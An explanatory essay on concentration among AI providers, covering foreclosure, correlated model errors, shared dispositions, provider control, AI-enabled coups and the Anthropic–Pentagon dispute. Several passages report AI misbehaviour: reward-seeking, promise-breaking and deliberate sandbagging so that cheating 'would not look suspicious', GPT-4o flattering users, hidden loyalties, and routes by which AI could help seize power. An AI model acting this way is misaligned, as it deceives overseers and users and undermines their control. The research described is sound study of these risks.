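The objection is right about faults that customers notice and dislike. If a model keeps inventing legal cases, law firms will leave it, provided that a better model exists and switching is easy, and competition makes both conditions more likely.

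Competition between providers corrects a model's faults much less well when the customer benefits from them. A seller has no reason to abandon a model for keeping prices high. In Lee's markets, four sellers using Claude earned about 60% more than four using DeepSeek, so competition for sellers' business might reward providers for the disposition that harms shoppers. But DeepSeek sellers earned more than the Claude sellers they competed against, so a single seller might prefer the model that undercuts. Neither result gives sellers a reason to choose a model because it benefits shoppers.

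Market power and bad values are separate problems that make each other worse. Reducing market power makes it easier for customers to switch providers, but they switch only to protect their own interests.

### When a provider competes with its own customers

Breadth and market power combine most clearly when a provider sells both access to its model and products built on it. For example, a company that makes a coding tool may depend on a provider that sells a competing one. The provider could weaken that company by giving it slower service, shorter context limits or fewer features, without raising the price. Economists call this vertical foreclosure.

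*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models a provider's choice of whether to slow a rival's service. Suppose the provider earns $10 from each user of its own tool and $3 from each user of a rival tool that runs on its model. If it slows the rival's service and the rival loses 100 users, the provider loses $300. It gains $600 if 60 of those users move to its own tool, but only $200 if 20 do, in which case it would have done better to leave the service alone.

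In Besanson's model, the provider gives its own product better service when

α × m × S × (1 − S + s) > p × ρ × η / q.

The left side is what the provider gains by drawing users to its own product, where α is the share of a product's quality that depends on the model's service, m is the provider's profit margin on its own product, S is that product's market share and s is each rival's share. The right side is the access revenue the provider risks losing, where p is the price of access, ρ is the probability that a rival buys it, q is the quality of service the rival gets and η measures how strongly rivals respond to that quality, including by moving to another provider. Rivals that can leave easily make η large and foreclosure unprofitable. Besanson notes that software for switching between models has this effect. The provider may treat rivals well at first and worse once they have built their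 products around its model and leaving has become expensive.

A general-purpose AI provider can put more businesses at a disadvantage than a specialized one can, because it supplies companies in fields such as law, coding and customer service and can launch its own product in any of them. The provider of a translation model, for example, can put only translation companies at a disadvantage.

Besanson also estimates the gap in service quality that each of four companies would have a reason to create, on a scale from 0 to 1, and puts Google highest at 0.27. That figure deserves little weight, because the formula can't produce a gap above about 0.08 with the values listed for Google. Besanson describes the estimates as illustrative, and the argument about incentives doesn't depend on them.

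Coding deserves close attention because model developers' own tools already receive most of the spending there. Anthropic's Claude Code competes with tools such as Cursor that use Claude models. Besanson found no public evidence by April 2026 that Anthropic favoured its own tool. He proposes that auditors test for this directly by sending identical requests through a provider's own product and through the service it sells to others, and comparing speed, errors and limits over several months.

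A provider can also keep its best model from most customers. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only about a dozen partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Such a restriction may protect the public, but it can deprive competitors of a valuable tool. Besanson would accept it as a safety measure if the provider publishes its reasons, includes competitors that have a legitimate need and sets out the conditions for a wider release. He judged that Anthropic had met these requirements, partly because its partners included Google and Microsoft.

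## What happens if a widely used model has faults or bad values?

A provider that charges fair prices and treats every customer alike can still sell a faulty model. The people a model replaces tend to make different mistakes from one another, but when many organisations rely on the same model, they make the same mistakes at the same time. Researchers call this monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out.

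### How a better algorithm can make everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even in normal conditions. The comparison with farming suggests that a shared algorithm works well until something unusual happens, and then fails everywhere. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than the evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest remaining candidate on its list.

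Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, one of whom is a star. A human evaluator ranks her first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. An algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two candidates on the same list, so one of them gets the star 85% of the time. If each firm uses its own human evaluator, the firm that hires first gets her 60% of the time. When it misses her, the second firm's evaluator, who ranks the candidates independently, places her above the other remaining candidate 70% of the time (the 60% when she is first, plus half of the 20% when she is second). One of the firms therefore gets her 88% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7).

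Each firm does better by switching to the algorithm, whatever its rival does. If its rival uses people, switching raises a firm's chance of getting the star from 44% to 50.5%. If its rival already uses the algorithm, switching raises the chance from 40.5% to 42.5%. Both firms therefore switch, and each ends up with a 42.5% chance instead of the 44% it would have if both used people. In this example, sharing the algorithm becomes better for the firms than both using people once the algorithm ranks the star first more than 76% of the time.

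Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that some algorithm will have this harmful effect whenever two conditions hold. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better, on average, than its second. The firm that hires second must also do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Some standard models of ranking meet both conditions, but others don't, and in one of those, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. Most of the losses they calculated are small. In one example with three candidates, the two firms lost about 4% of the value of their hires.

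Raghavan has since argued that the danger is modest. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) cite a proof that if firms can choose between shared and independent rankings, the total value of their hires is never less than half of the best possible total, and is usually much closer to the best. They also point out that a shared algorithm doesn't change the number of jobs, so it leaves the same number of people unemployed, though perhaps different people. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds that the harm to overall welfare is modest in its own model of a hiring market.

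These results are reassuring about hiring but less so about other uses. If every firm overlooks the same candidate, the job is still open to somebody else, but if every hospital uses a model that misses the same rare disease, no other patient benefits.

### How often do different models make the same mistake?

Customers who can choose among several models would be well protected if those models erred independently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On a separate leaderboard of 349 models, where questions usually had ten possible answers, the figure was 42%, compared with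 about 13% by chance.

Coming from the same company raised models' agreement by only about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Some models from different companies also seem to be closely related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

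Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If all the firms used one model, 75% of applicants would get no interview. If each firm ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get none (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Using several models therefore got many more people an interview than using one, but far fewer than random ranking would have. Some of that 20% may have been unsuited to the job, and good evaluators should agree about them.

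Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found similar agreement in forecasts. Spiro gave 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The outcomes were already known, but the models received only the question and some background. Each error was the model's probability of "yes" minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The errors had a correlation of 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. The results barely changed when Spiro left out the quarter or so of questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

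If k forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, averaging their forecasts is as useful as averaging

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. With three models and the average correlation of 0.77, this comes to about 1.2 forecasters. Spiro gives a slightly higher figure, 1.3, but either way the second and third models add little.

However, this measure exaggerates how much the models share faults. If two forecasters both give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, they are off by 0.5 in the same direction however it lands, so their errors have a correlation of 1 even though neither has made a mistake. The models also made avoidable errors, since the combined forecast of Metaculus's human users had an average squared error of 0.084 on the same questions, compared with 0.161 for the best model.

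### Do people pick up a model's biases?

Spiro also looked for signs that forecasters had absorbed the models' biases. On 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Spiro compared the last human forecast before that month with the first one after 1 February 2023. The human forecasts had moved slightly towards the models' predictions, but they had also moved towards the truth. With that accounted for, any further influence from the models was too small to distinguish from zero.

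This is only weak evidence that biases don't spread. The test had about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus attracts unusually skilled forecasters. Forecasts in the second set could date from as little as two months after ChatGPT's release, before the three models in the study existed.

People may already have had many of the same biases. Before ChatGPT, Metaculus users overestimated the chance of events in technology by 25 percentage points on average, and so did the models. Across five subjects, the human and model biases correlated at 0.87. That similarity disappeared after ChatGPT's release, but with only five subjects, both results could be largely due to chance. Spiro suspects the models learned the biases from human writing. If so, the danger is that a model will agree with someone when a colleague might have disagreed.

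### What counts as an independent error?

Any claim that models make the same mistakes "too often" needs an estimate of how often independent models would do so. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much the conclusion depends on that estimate. Suppose two students each answer half the questions in an exam correctly. Someone who knows only their scores would expect them to both be right or both be wrong on half the questions (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5). But if half the questions are very easy and half are very hard, both students may get all the easy ones right and all the hard ones wrong without either copying the other.

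The researchers reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, this time allowing for difficulty. They borrowed a method from educational testing in which the probability of a correct answer rises with

aθ + d,

where θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Most of the unexplained agreement shrank a great deal, and some of it turned slightly negative.

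But this correction can also hide a real monoculture, because it estimates a question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, the models hardly seemed correlated. The correlation reappeared as they added other companies' models. They could not tell whether the models on the first leaderboard were independent or only looked that way because they were all too similar.

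For a customer who uses one model to check another, the number of errors the two share matters more than the reason they share them. A hospital that checks diagnoses this way is equally unprotected whether both models fail because the case is hard or because they learned from the same data. The reason does affect the remedy, since a model trained on different data may catch errors that come from shared data, but adding another similar model won't help with a question that is hard for all of them.

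Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, explain mathematically how shared data can create such a blind spot. Suppose one applicant in 10,000 belongs to a group of qualified people whose records look unusual. A random sample of 10,000 past applicants has a 37% chance of containing nobody from that group. If twenty companies train models on a sample that misses the group, all twenty may reject the group's next applicant. Reducing the chance of missing the group to below 1% takes about 4.6 times as much data. Training several models on the same data does help when a mistake comes from random choices made during training, because separate runs can then go wrong on different people.

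Spiro lists overlapping training data, similar model designs and similar fine-tuning as possible reasons the three companies' forecasts went wrong together. The study didn't separate these causes.

### What a second provider adds

Suppose two models each answer 5% of questions wrongly, and a company has a person check whenever they disagree. If their errors are independent and each question has three equally likely wrong answers, the models give the same wrong answer to about 0.08% of questions. Suppose instead that when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time, and 60% of those shared failures produce the same answer. The models then give the same wrong answer to 1.5% of questions, about 18 times as many. The second model still catches 70% of the first model's mistakes, which may well be worth paying for, but a company that had assumed independence would be far less safe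 than it thought.

Using one model to grade another has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as graders overrated less accurate models, because they marked wrong answers as correct when the graders would have given the same answers. The effect was often strongest for models from the grader's own company. A company that uses a grader from another provider avoids some of this favouritism but not the errors that all the models share.

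### Why breadth matters more for values

A bad disposition, such as a tendency to flatter users or hide failures, can affect almost any task, while a factual error usually affects a limited set of questions. A general model that flatters users might praise a bad business plan, agree with a patient's mistaken self-diagnosis and tell a manager that faulty software is ready to sell.

Restricting a model to a bounded task limits the damage it can do because it makes fewer decisions and has fewer tools. For example, a hospital could give a general model access only to its appointment calendar. That would protect patient records, but it wouldn't change how the same model behaves for an insurer or a court.

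Shared dispositions also don't cancel out. Suppose 10,000 purchasing managers each lean towards or away from a certain supplier, typically by 5 percentage points and independently of one another. Their average lean would typically be about 0.05 points (5 ÷ √10,000). If they all follow a model that leans 5 points towards the supplier, the average is 5 points. This example somewhat overstates how well people's biases cancel out, because those biases aren't independent either. Hedden and Raghavan cite studies in which hiring managers tended to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents.

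Having one model can also make a bias easier to find and correct. Hedden and Raghavan note that when a single algorithm ranks all the candidates, investigators can trace discrimination to it instead of untangling the choices of many firms. A provider that wants to correct the fault can then do so for everyone, but an owner who deliberately biased the model would not want to.

### Do copies of one model act as one?

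Copies with the same bad disposition could do much more harm if they worked together. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, argued in a comment on Barnett's 2023 post that AI was heading towards a single unified entity. He said the important question was whether the copies would form factions and struggle for power, as people in an organisation do. Different instructions were the only thing he could think of that might set ChatGPT's copies against each other, and he doubted they would be enough.

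Barnett thought this was speculative, since nobody had yet seen groups of GPT-4 copies coordinate. By "unified entity" he meant something that acts as a whole, as the neurons in a brain do. He also compared GPT-4 to a human assistant, who can do many kinds of work without making human labour less specialised. Kokotajlo agreed that AI would look more like Drexler's picture if different companies owned millions of different fine-tuned versions of the largest models, but he saw that happening only with smaller models.

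Barnett was right that identical weights don't prove coordination. Another commenter reported that after he tricked GPT-4 into breaking its rules, a new session could spot the violation in the output, so one copy doesn't automatically hide another's violations. But Barnett's description of GPT-4 as a bounded service fits the AI agents of 2026 less well, because they work over many steps and some work in groups.

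In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), Ngo thought that a group of AI copies would probably pursue goals less single-mindedly than one equally capable system, because individual members might develop different goals. He also thought competition between members could push the group towards dangerous behaviour, and that developers might find a group harder to retrain than a single system. A commenter suggested testing whether two sets of computers form one AI or two by cutting all the cables between them and seeing whether each side still pursues a goal by itself. Copies of a chatbot in separate companies would count as separate systems under this test, but they would still tend to make the same choice in the same situation, which is enough to spread a bad disposition.

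### Can a disposition pass between models?

If thousands of products use one base model, its dispositions can reach all of them directly. They might also pass to a new model through training data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Cloud and colleagues told one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned another model, the student, on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose cats, though the numbers had nothing to do with animals. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning, and they did not find it when the teacher and the student came from different base models.

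If harmful traits spread this way, a developer could filter out every suspicious sentence and still pass them on. But Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. In one test, training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher model raised the share of answers that mentioned wolves from about 9% to 50%. The share was only 13% when the researchers tested the model without the opening instruction that had accompanied the training examples. The effect disappeared when they adjusted all of the model's weights instead of using LoRA, a common method that requires less computation and trains a small addition to the weights while leaving the originals unchanged.

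These results make it unlikely that subliminal learning would accidentally spread traits across the whole industry, but they don't rule out spread within one company. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Nief's group couldn't investigate those models in the same way because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning.

### How training could give rival models the same disposition

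Rival models could also develop the same disposition separately if their developers train them in similar ways. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the results, and the training process strengthens the behaviour that scored well. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to work out what the grader will reward and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the right things, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of the two it has learned.

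A model can seek reward without cheating. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could rig the tests for its own computer code but decides not to because a grader would probably notice. The model behaves as its developers want, but its reason for doing so disappears when nobody is checking.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate the two. The researchers took snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. In the other's, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leaders preferred finishing the task. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.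 The table gives the share of attempts in which each copy broke the promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The large difference in the later snapshot is strong evidence that its belief about the grader drove its choice. On average across 14 coding tests, the snapshots also sided more with the grader as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. None of the snapshots had received safety training, so the figures don't show how often the o3 that customers used would break a promise.

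Other companies' models have shown signs of similar behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that early snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check. A Claude Mythos model that had obtained the answers to a task without permission deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This is a reason not to assume that every provider's models become reward-seekers, but it doesn't undermine the o3 result, since the two models were trained differently.

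More varied training may make reward-seeking more likely, as *Physics of RL* proposes using a simple mathematical model. Suppose a model gets 1,000 rounds of training spread over 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind is reinforced in about 100 rounds, while the habit of working out what the grader wants can be reinforced in all 1,000. With 100 kinds of task, the trick is reinforced in only about 10 rounds, but the habit can still be reinforced in all 1,000. With enough variety, the habit can become dominant even if it is rare at first.

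Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework that could help test this hypothesis by measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers report checking the framework against real training runs, but those checks do not establish that the broadest commercial models seek reward the most. If the hypothesis is right, the training that makes a model useful for thousands of jobs also makes it more likely to behave well mainly where it expects someone to check. Several competing providers could then have the same problem, since they all need broad models.

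### When one decision reaches every user

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, sometimes encouraging anger or impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained the following month that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signals that limited flattery. The update did well in automated tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt it was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

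Users' approval had helped cause this fault, so competition for their approval might have made it worse. Because OpenAI controlled the model centrally, a single release spread the flattery to a huge number of people within days, and OpenAI removed it just as quickly with one decision. If OpenAI had published the weights, it could not have made everyone stop using them.

A provider can also stop a fault before release. If tests showed a new model deceiving its users and the company decided not to sell it, that one decision would protect all its customers without any of them having to discover the problem. But this protection depends on the company's standards and on tests that a reward-seeking model might pass despite its faults.

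An outage is a simpler kind of shared failure. On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT, OpenAI's video service Sora and the service that other companies use to run its models were down or badly impaired for more than four hours. OpenAI traced the failure to new monitoring software that had overloaded the systems controlling its servers. Customers notice an outage almost at once, and those with an account at another provider can move urgent work there if their software allows it. This keeps the work going even if the other model has many of the same blind spots as OpenAI's.

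## Who controls a large provider, and what could they do with it?

A model with bad values is a different problem from a model that faithfully serves the wrong people. Suppose a provider's chief executive secretly owns a drug supplier and has the provider's model steer hospitals towards it. Better testing could help a provider remove an accidental bias, but it would only help this executive confirm that the deliberate one works.

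Progress in alignment can also make a provider's owner more dangerous, because the model will follow the owner's wishes more reliably. Developers can train a model to refuse some orders even from its owner, but if the model misjudges which orders to refuse, the owner may find it hard to correct.

### What a provider can change

A provider can influence what its models do and who benefits in several ways. One is through system instructions, which the model receives before the user's message and which specify how it should behave. The provider writes these for its own chatbot, but businesses that build products on the model usually write their own.

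| Lever | What the provider decides | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's abilities and dispositions | Its answers and any published principles, but rarely the training data or what the graders rewarded |
| System instructions | How the provider's own chatbot behaves | The text, if the provider publishes it, but not whether that is the text in use |
| Access | Who may use which model, and for what | Public bans and launches, but often not private refusals or slower service |
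| Pricing | Who can afford heavy use | List prices, but not private discounts |
| Logs | What to keep and study of customers' requests | The privacy policy, but not whether staff follow it |
| Updates | When a model changes or disappears | Announced versions, but not always smaller changes |

Outsiders can see a model's behaviour much better than the reasons for it. A researcher who suspects a political bias can send a model thousands of questions, but can't easily tell whether the bias comes from the model's training or its instructions. The researcher also can't see the model's private conversations with other people.

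Some customers can limit the provider's control over a model. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes one example, the version of Claude that Anthropic supplied to the US military. Once the military had installed the model, Anthropic couldn't read the requests, alter the model or shut it down. To change it, Anthropic had to train a replacement, which the military and its cloud suppliers tested before use. A company that downloads an open-weight model has similar protection, though in both cases the developer still decided how to train the model.

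### What happened with Grok in 2025

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions in public on the social network X. In February 2025, users discovered that its system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added the instruction without approval.

On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and began publishing them. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler in a series of posts. xAI attributed the posts to an update to the software around the underlying model, not to the model itself. The update had been live for 16 hours.

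Smaller changes are harder to notice. That same July, Musk objected when Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and promised to fix the answer. The next day Grok named low birth rates instead. The New York Times later asked Grok 41 political questions under several versions of its published instructions. By 11 July, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right since May, while about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left.

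These incidents are good evidence that a few people, or perhaps one employee, can change within hours what a chatbot tells everyone, but not that users believed it. Because Grok also posts in public, people caught the worst failures quickly. They might have taken longer to notice the same answers if those had appeared only in private chats.

### Can a chatbot change people's political views?

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, and rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale. Further training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.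 The most persuasive combination moved opinions by about 16 points on average, but around 30% of the factual claims it produced were inaccurate.

A provider can use both of the methods that worked best, training and instructions, but so can others. With the extra training, a small open-weight model became about as persuasive as GPT-4o. A large provider's main advantage is that millions of people already talk to its chatbot.

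Conversations with AI models changed voters' preferences less in the United States than in Canada and Poland. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the models moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

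Moving a point on these scales does not necessarily change how someone votes. The participants had also agreed to a political conversation, which many people would avoid, and the models were openly arguing for a side. A provider that wanted to influence an election would more likely slant ordinary answers. Fisher and colleagues tested something closer to that with about 300 Americans in *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025). People who worked with a slanted model moved towards its views even when these went against their own party, but the study is too small to show how large the effect would be in a real campaign.

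Even a weak effect can matter if one provider has enough users. Suppose a fifth of voters discuss an election with the same chatbot, and it persuades 5% of them to switch from one candidate to the other. That moves 1% of all voters and changes the margin by 2 percentage points. If those users were split evenly between two chatbots that leaned in opposite directions, the effects would cancel out.

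### Could a small group use AI to seize power?

When someone influences an election, other people can still resist. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove much of that resistance. The three work with Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They start from the fact that nobody has ever seized or held a country alone. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse or warn others.

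Replacing people with loyal AI systems could make a plot much more likely to stay secret. Suppose a plot needs 100 people, each with an independent 2% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is about 13% (0.98¹⁰⁰). If loyal AI systems replace 90 of them, that chance rises to about 82% (0.98¹⁰). The real chances are unknown, and people's decisions to resist aren't independent. One refusal encourages others, which makes a workforce that never refuses more valuable to a plotter.

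The simplest route is to build systems that are openly loyal to one leader. A head of state could order military AI that obeys him personally, much as Dai imagined a workforce loyal to a chief executive. This requires machines that can do the work of soldiers and officials, and enough political control to put them in place. Davidson and colleagues propose rules that require AI in government to obey the law and forbid it from being loyal to an individual. They also propose that several people or institutions share control of military systems. Having many AI providers gives little protection here, because the leader can still buy such a system from a tenth provider if nine refuse to build it.

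Hidden loyalties depend much more on concentration. A model with a hidden loyalty appears to work normally but secretly serves someone, such as a company executive or a foreign government that has broken into the company. Whoever plants the loyalty needs enough access to influence training unnoticed. The model then has to pass its tests and be deployed in important roles. If many institutions use the same model, tampering with it once affects them all, and a provider that uses its models to build their successors might pass the loyalty on. Strong security, rules that prevent anyone from changing the training alone, independent audits, and using models from different providers to check one another would make this harder.

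*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that tested whether auditors could find a model's concealed aim. Marks and colleagues trained the model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to investigate. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the aim. The fourth could only send the model requests, as a customer would, and failed. The result is encouraging for audits with full access, but the teams knew there was something to find, and nobody was trying to obstruct them.

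The remaining route is exclusive access to the most capable systems. A group with far better AI than anyone else has could use it for strategy, hacking or designing weapons. Concentration matters most directly for this route, because the group needs a large lead, or at least a capability that nobody else can match in time. Davidson and colleagues think such a lead could appear quickly if AI takes over AI research. They recommend giving several independent institutions access to the best capabilities and telling outsiders what the systems can do.

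The gap between rival developers in 2026 was small enough to offer some protection against this. But an unreleased model could be further ahead, and even a three-month lead might be enough for someone who needs only one successful attack.

All three routes require AI that can replace a large part of a government or overpower it, and people would still need time to put it to use. The argument is therefore better as a reason to put safeguards in place early than as a forecast. In the discussion under the online version of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter added that a person attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI with power and would have few humans left to control it. If the AI had goals of its own, it could then take over, so a single model could both serve the wrong people and have bad values.

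### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic and the US government fought in court over who should decide what Anthropic's model, Claude, may do. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine can choose and attack targets without a human decision.

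That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but wanted to keep those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible when they wrote existing law. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

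Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which would have a veto over it, and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security and designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

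Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower and excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei, gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also objected that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He later explained that, according to Anthropic's leaders, the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about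 Claude's use in a particular operation, although Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to it.

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon under two laws, which sent the cases to two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. On 8 April, a panel of the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit declined to do the same. The Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the panel did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during a war.

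On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The government had not disputed the evidence that Anthropic couldn't access a model once the military had installed it, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings nobody can read. The only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was that the Pentagon didn't trust it. Lin concluded that officials had punished the company for criticising them, which violated the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei about a possible contract the day after the designation, writing, "I think we are very close here." She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

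On 25 September, the appeals court reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into the model before delivery, and that these had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. The question about the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The majority therefore didn't need to believe that Anthropic could interfere with Claude remotely. Katsas rejected the free-speech claim because, in his view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

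The two courts disagreed partly because they were applying different laws. The law in the California case concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The Washington majority took "manipulate" to mean skilful control, which doesn't require a bad motive. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the judges looked at what Anthropic does rather than why. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, thinks this reading endangers any contractor with openly stated licence terms. Judge Karen Henderson argued similarly in her dissent that the law doesn't reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic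 as supply chain risk*, 2026). But the wording of the laws can't explain why the courts also disagreed about free speech and fair procedure.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expected the court to agree because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

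### Is a provider's influence a security risk?

The government's best argument is that a commander who relies on a model needs to know it will work, but its developer shaped it in ways the commander can't fully inspect. That argument doesn't depend on whether Anthropic behaved badly. At the oral argument in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. There is also a democratic argument, which is that voters can remove a president who misuses the military but not the head of an AI company.

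The premise is right, but it applies to every provider. A company that had planted a hidden loyalty in its model would have good reason to accept the Pentagon's terms, so a provider's willingness to sign is little evidence of whether its model is safe. Anthropic stated its two limits openly, so the Pentagon could plan around them. If the government treats openly stated limits as a threat, other companies may decide not to state any.

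A democratic argument also supports Anthropic. The uses it refused, mass surveillance and weapons that need no human decision, could help a leader act without other people's cooperation. A provider's refusal would then be one of the few remaining obstacles. It was a weak obstacle in this case, because OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

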